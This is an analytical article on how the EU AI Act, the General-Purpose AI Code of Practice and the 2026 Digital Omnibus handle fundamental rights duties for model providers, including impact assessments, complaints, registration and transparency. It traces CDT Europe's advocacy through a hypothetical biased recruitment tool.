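Industry thought even the reduced duties were too much. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, said in its *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that the EU should regulate uses of AI and not the technology, and that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had reversed this approach. She also warned that compliance would take a lot of companies' resources. She fairly described how far the law had moved from regulating uses since 2021, but "last-minute" is an exaggeration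 because Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models six months earlier.

Matthias Spielkamp, executive director of AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the deal's transparency requirements for general-purpose AI, including those on energy use, according to European AI Fund's round-up. But his organisation had "strongly advocated for much further-reaching obligations", among them protection for the click workers who label data and accountability across the whole value chain. CDT Europe's explainer contains no such specific demands about model providers.

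In CDT's March 2024 newsletter, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, CDT Europe's counsel and director of its Equity and Data Programme, called the Act as a whole "a mixed bag" for human rights advocates. She was glad that it foregrounds privacy and other rights, but thought it had too many exemptions that could expose people to harmful AI systems, particularly people in vulnerable situations such as at borders. The newsletter adds that the exceptions for police facial recognition threatened to "swallow the rule" and that governments could over-exploit the national security exemption. Her complaint was about what states may do with AI. The newsletter mentions the requirements for general-purpose AI only as one of the topics CDT Europe had summarised in a blog post.

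## Which transparency and rights duties did CDT Europe want, and do they bind model providers?

In its June and July 2023 bulletins, CDT Europe backed fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), a right to complain to a national authority, effective remedies, and public registration of high-risk systems. The final Act contains some version of each, but these measures concern AI systems and the organisations that use them. A job applicant harmed by a tool built on a general-purpose AI model cannot use any of these measures against the model's provider. From late 2024, CDT Europe tried to use the code of practice to add fundamental rights risks to model providers' own duties, with partial success.

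### What became of the 2023 demands

Parliament's text required every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using it. According to Ceraulo and Reis, the assessment had to cover at least the system's purpose, the groups of people it was likely to affect, its impact on their rights (particularly those of marginalised groups) and a plan for reducing the risks. The deployer also had to give representatives of the affected groups, such as equality bodies, trade unions, and consumer and data protection agencies, six weeks to comment.

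The final Act dropped the six-week consultation and exempted most private deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys the recruitment tool therefore has to do a FRIA, but a supermarket chain does not, although it may rank far more people.

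Even the council could go ahead with deployment after a poor result. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan noted that a deployer must notify the authority of the result, but that the authority need not approve it and has no explicit power to stop the deployment.

CDT Europe had also wanted penalties for harm. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended Act's enforcement provisions, lists the breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not their duty to carry out a FRIA under Article 27. Governments must set the penalties for any other infringement, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA may vary a lot between countries.

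The right to complain fared better in the negotiations. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The complainant need not be the victim, so a rights group could complain about a tool whose victims don't know it exists. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

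Parliament had wanted a right to challenge an authority's decision in court, as Ceraulo and Reis reported in June. The final Act mostly leaves remedies to other laws, on the grounds that EU and national law already provide effective ones (European Commission's *Recital 170*). The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and would most obviously sue the employer that rejected her.

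Negotiators compromised on registration. The Council wanted to exempt systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control from the public database, and CDT Europe urged negotiators to reject the exemption. Article 49 of the final Act requires registration of these systems, but in a section of the database that only authorities can see, which defeats the purpose of a public register. The duty to register falls on system providers and on public bodies that deploy systems. Parliament had wanted providers to register foundation models too, but the final register covers only systems.

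### Where would a complaint about the model go?

Suppose the applicant finds out that the bias came from the lab's model. The national authority can investigate the software firm and the employer, but it cannot act against the lab, because the Commission has exclusive competence over GPAI models. Under Article 89, the software firm, as a downstream provider, can formally complain about the lab to the Commission's AI Office. The Act gives the applicant no equivalent right. She can write to the AI Office, but Article 85 does not require it to take her letter into account.

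Her position may be better if the lab also made the tool. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, the AI Office supervises AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the underlying model, with some exceptions. A complaint about such a tool could lead to action against the lab, but over its duties as a system provider rather than as a model provider. National authorities still supervise employers that only use the tool.

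Article 86 also gives her a right to an explanation, but only from the employer, who must explain the role of a high-risk system in the decision and the decision's main elements. She could learn from this that the ranking ruled her out, but not whether the lab had ever tested its model for bias against women.

The Commission can fine the lab, but the applicant would get none of the money. When national authorities fine the provider or deployer of a system, they must consider, where appropriate, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. The rules for fining model providers mention the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but not the number of people affected.

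### Who gets to see what?

Model providers must be transparent, but mostly to the authorities. The last two rows below apply to models with systemic risk, and the fourth row describes what providers agree to when they sign the code of practice.

| Information | Authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training and testing | On request | No general duty | No |
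| Capabilities and limitations of the model | On request | Yes | No |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework and model reports | Yes | Only what is public | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Serious incident reports | Yes | No | No |

CDT Europe thought downstream providers should get much more information. In comments on the code's first draft, CDT Europe (2024) objected that only the AI Office would see how a lab had designed and trained its model, looked for biased data, and tested the model. It wanted labs to share all this with downstream providers, and to explain why they chose particular tests and what those tests' known weaknesses were. It also thought labs should have to disclose when they had done nothing about a problem, because the downstream provider would then have to deal with it alone.

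This is the most practical part of CDT Europe's work on model providers. The software firm would not know where to look if it had only a general statement that the model may be biased.

The third draft of the Code of Practice, published in March 2025, still did not require labs to pass on their measures for detecting bias in the data, only to document them, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The draft did include a general commitment to share whatever else downstream providers needed to understand the model, but CDT doubted that labs would do so without a specific requirement.

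The provisions on publication became less favourable to the public during the drafting. The second draft encouraged labs to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed, while the third required publication only where it was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final code keeps that condition and calls only for summaries, so the lab makes the first judgement about whether anyone outside needs to read its report. Redaction would have been enough to protect the details that there are good reasons to withhold, such as how to get around a safeguard.

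### The fight over rights in the code of practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties it helps them with whether or not they sign. Its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, determines which risks signatories must assess before releasing a model.

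CDT Europe thought the first draft ranked risks in the wrong order, with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at the top and "large-scale illegal discrimination" at the bottom. It wanted the drafters to delete "large-scale", because the term could lead labs to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to AI models. It also asked them to add invasions of privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent to the list.

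CDT Europe had a weaker case for moving the catastrophic risks down the list. It relied on studies from 2024 that found little evidence that AI models added much to those dangers beyond what existing technology made possible. But those studies could only cover models that researchers had tested, and the code was also meant for models not yet built. A lab that can pay to train one of the world's most advanced models can probably afford to test it for both bias and bioweapons risks. CDT Europe's concern about limited resources makes more sense for small companies and open-source projects.

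CDT Europe also warned that vague categories such as disinformation could lead labs to suppress legitimate speech, and it asked the drafters to protect free expression explicitly.

The third draft instead moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*). Only four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Lazaro Cabrera wrote for CDT Europe's side of the debate, and Caroli had helped to negotiate the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

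The drafters wrote that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports a related explanation, that a developer cannot know all the uses of a general-purpose model, so responsibility should lie with downstream providers. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument in 2023.

CDT answered that the rules for AI systems leave gaps. A tool built on a powerful model may not be high-risk, in which case most of those rules don't apply. If it is high-risk, its provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. CDT concluded that this excludes risks that come from the model. That goes a little too far, because the software firm can work around the model's bias by hiding names from it. But every other firm that uses the model then has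 to work around that bias too.

The other laws have gaps too. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies, does not require any assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case.

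CDT Europe also signed *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from groups and individuals including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. Another defence of the draft was that compliance would be easier if the code followed safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to address human rights meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. Existing practice is a poor guide to what a new law requires, especially when the companies chose it themselves.

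The hardest question was how to interpret the Act's definition of systemic risk. The drafters read the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" as excluding harms that weaker models also cause. CDT thought scale should count too, because a bias does more damage when thousands of products share it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that the Act's lead negotiators took a similar view in a letter to the Commission. CDT also cited research in which larger models processed African-American English better but could show more prejudice against its speakers.

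That research shows that bias can grow with capability, but not that it is specific to the most capable models. The drafters have the stronger argument on the definition's wording alone. But the Act's recitals list harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, so an interpretation under which they almost never qualify is hard to reconcile with what legislators wrote.

### What the final code requires

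The final code, published on 10 July 2025, gave more weight to fundamental rights but did not make them compulsory in the same way as the four specified risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess those four risks. Each signatory must also list other risks that its model might pose, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which of them are systemic.

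The examples that signatories must draw on include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. CDT Europe had asked for all of these to be included. But the appendices in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* show that the code keeps the Act's condition about high-impact capabilities, so the lab could list bias in ranking CVs and then remove it from the list. The chapter would then not commit the lab to analysing that bias further or having outside evaluators test for it. The lab would still have to keep a record of its key decisions, and the AI Office could ask to see that record.

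The chairs and vice-chairs maintained the narrow reading in a statement published with the final chapter. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition and said they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

Under the code, a signatory that learns after release that its model was involved, even indirectly, in an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights must report this to the AI Office, normally within 15 days. (The deadline for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days.) Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment tool could qualify, even if the lab had removed bias from its list of risks. Signatories must also tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents, so the applicant could inform the lab herself. This is probably the closest she can come to holding the lab to account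 under the Act, and it depends on someone tracing the harm back to the model.

Benifei, one of Parliament's two negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final draft, according to IAPP. That is fair if he was comparing it with the third draft, but the first draft had already treated at least some discrimination as a systemic risk. Industry had the opposite complaint. Boniface de Champris wrote in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) that the final code still put a disproportionate burden on providers.

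### Model duties now, impact assessments later

The duties for GPAI providers already apply. The Commission has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 but must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

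The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment tool (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)) and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 27 is one of these rules, so the duty to carry out FRIAs is also postponed to December 2027. Until then, a complaint that the city council has not done one could not point to a legal duty to do so.

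Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons for changing the Act: technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising companies and checking their systems. They also wrote that the changes would not lower the level of protection. The lack of standards is a good reason to give the software firm more time, since it would otherwise have to guess what counts as adequate accuracy or data quality. But FRIAs shouldn't be delayed for that reason, because the local council doesn't need a technical standard to ask which applicants might lose out.

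The delay also weakens the drafters' defence of the code. In March 2025, when they left most rights risks to the rules for AI systems, those rules were due to apply in August 2026. The applicant will now have to rely on discrimination and data protection law for at least 16 months longer than planned, while the lab can treat bias as someone else's responsibility.

The Omnibus did give CDT Europe something it had asked for, though in a different form. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies to systems, but the safeguards that the European Parliament and Council of the EU suggest include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse.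 A company that builds an image app on someone else's model will often depend on that model's provider for both.

The Omnibus also allows providers of AI models to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. A model provider can now use such data to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, but the new provision does not require it to.
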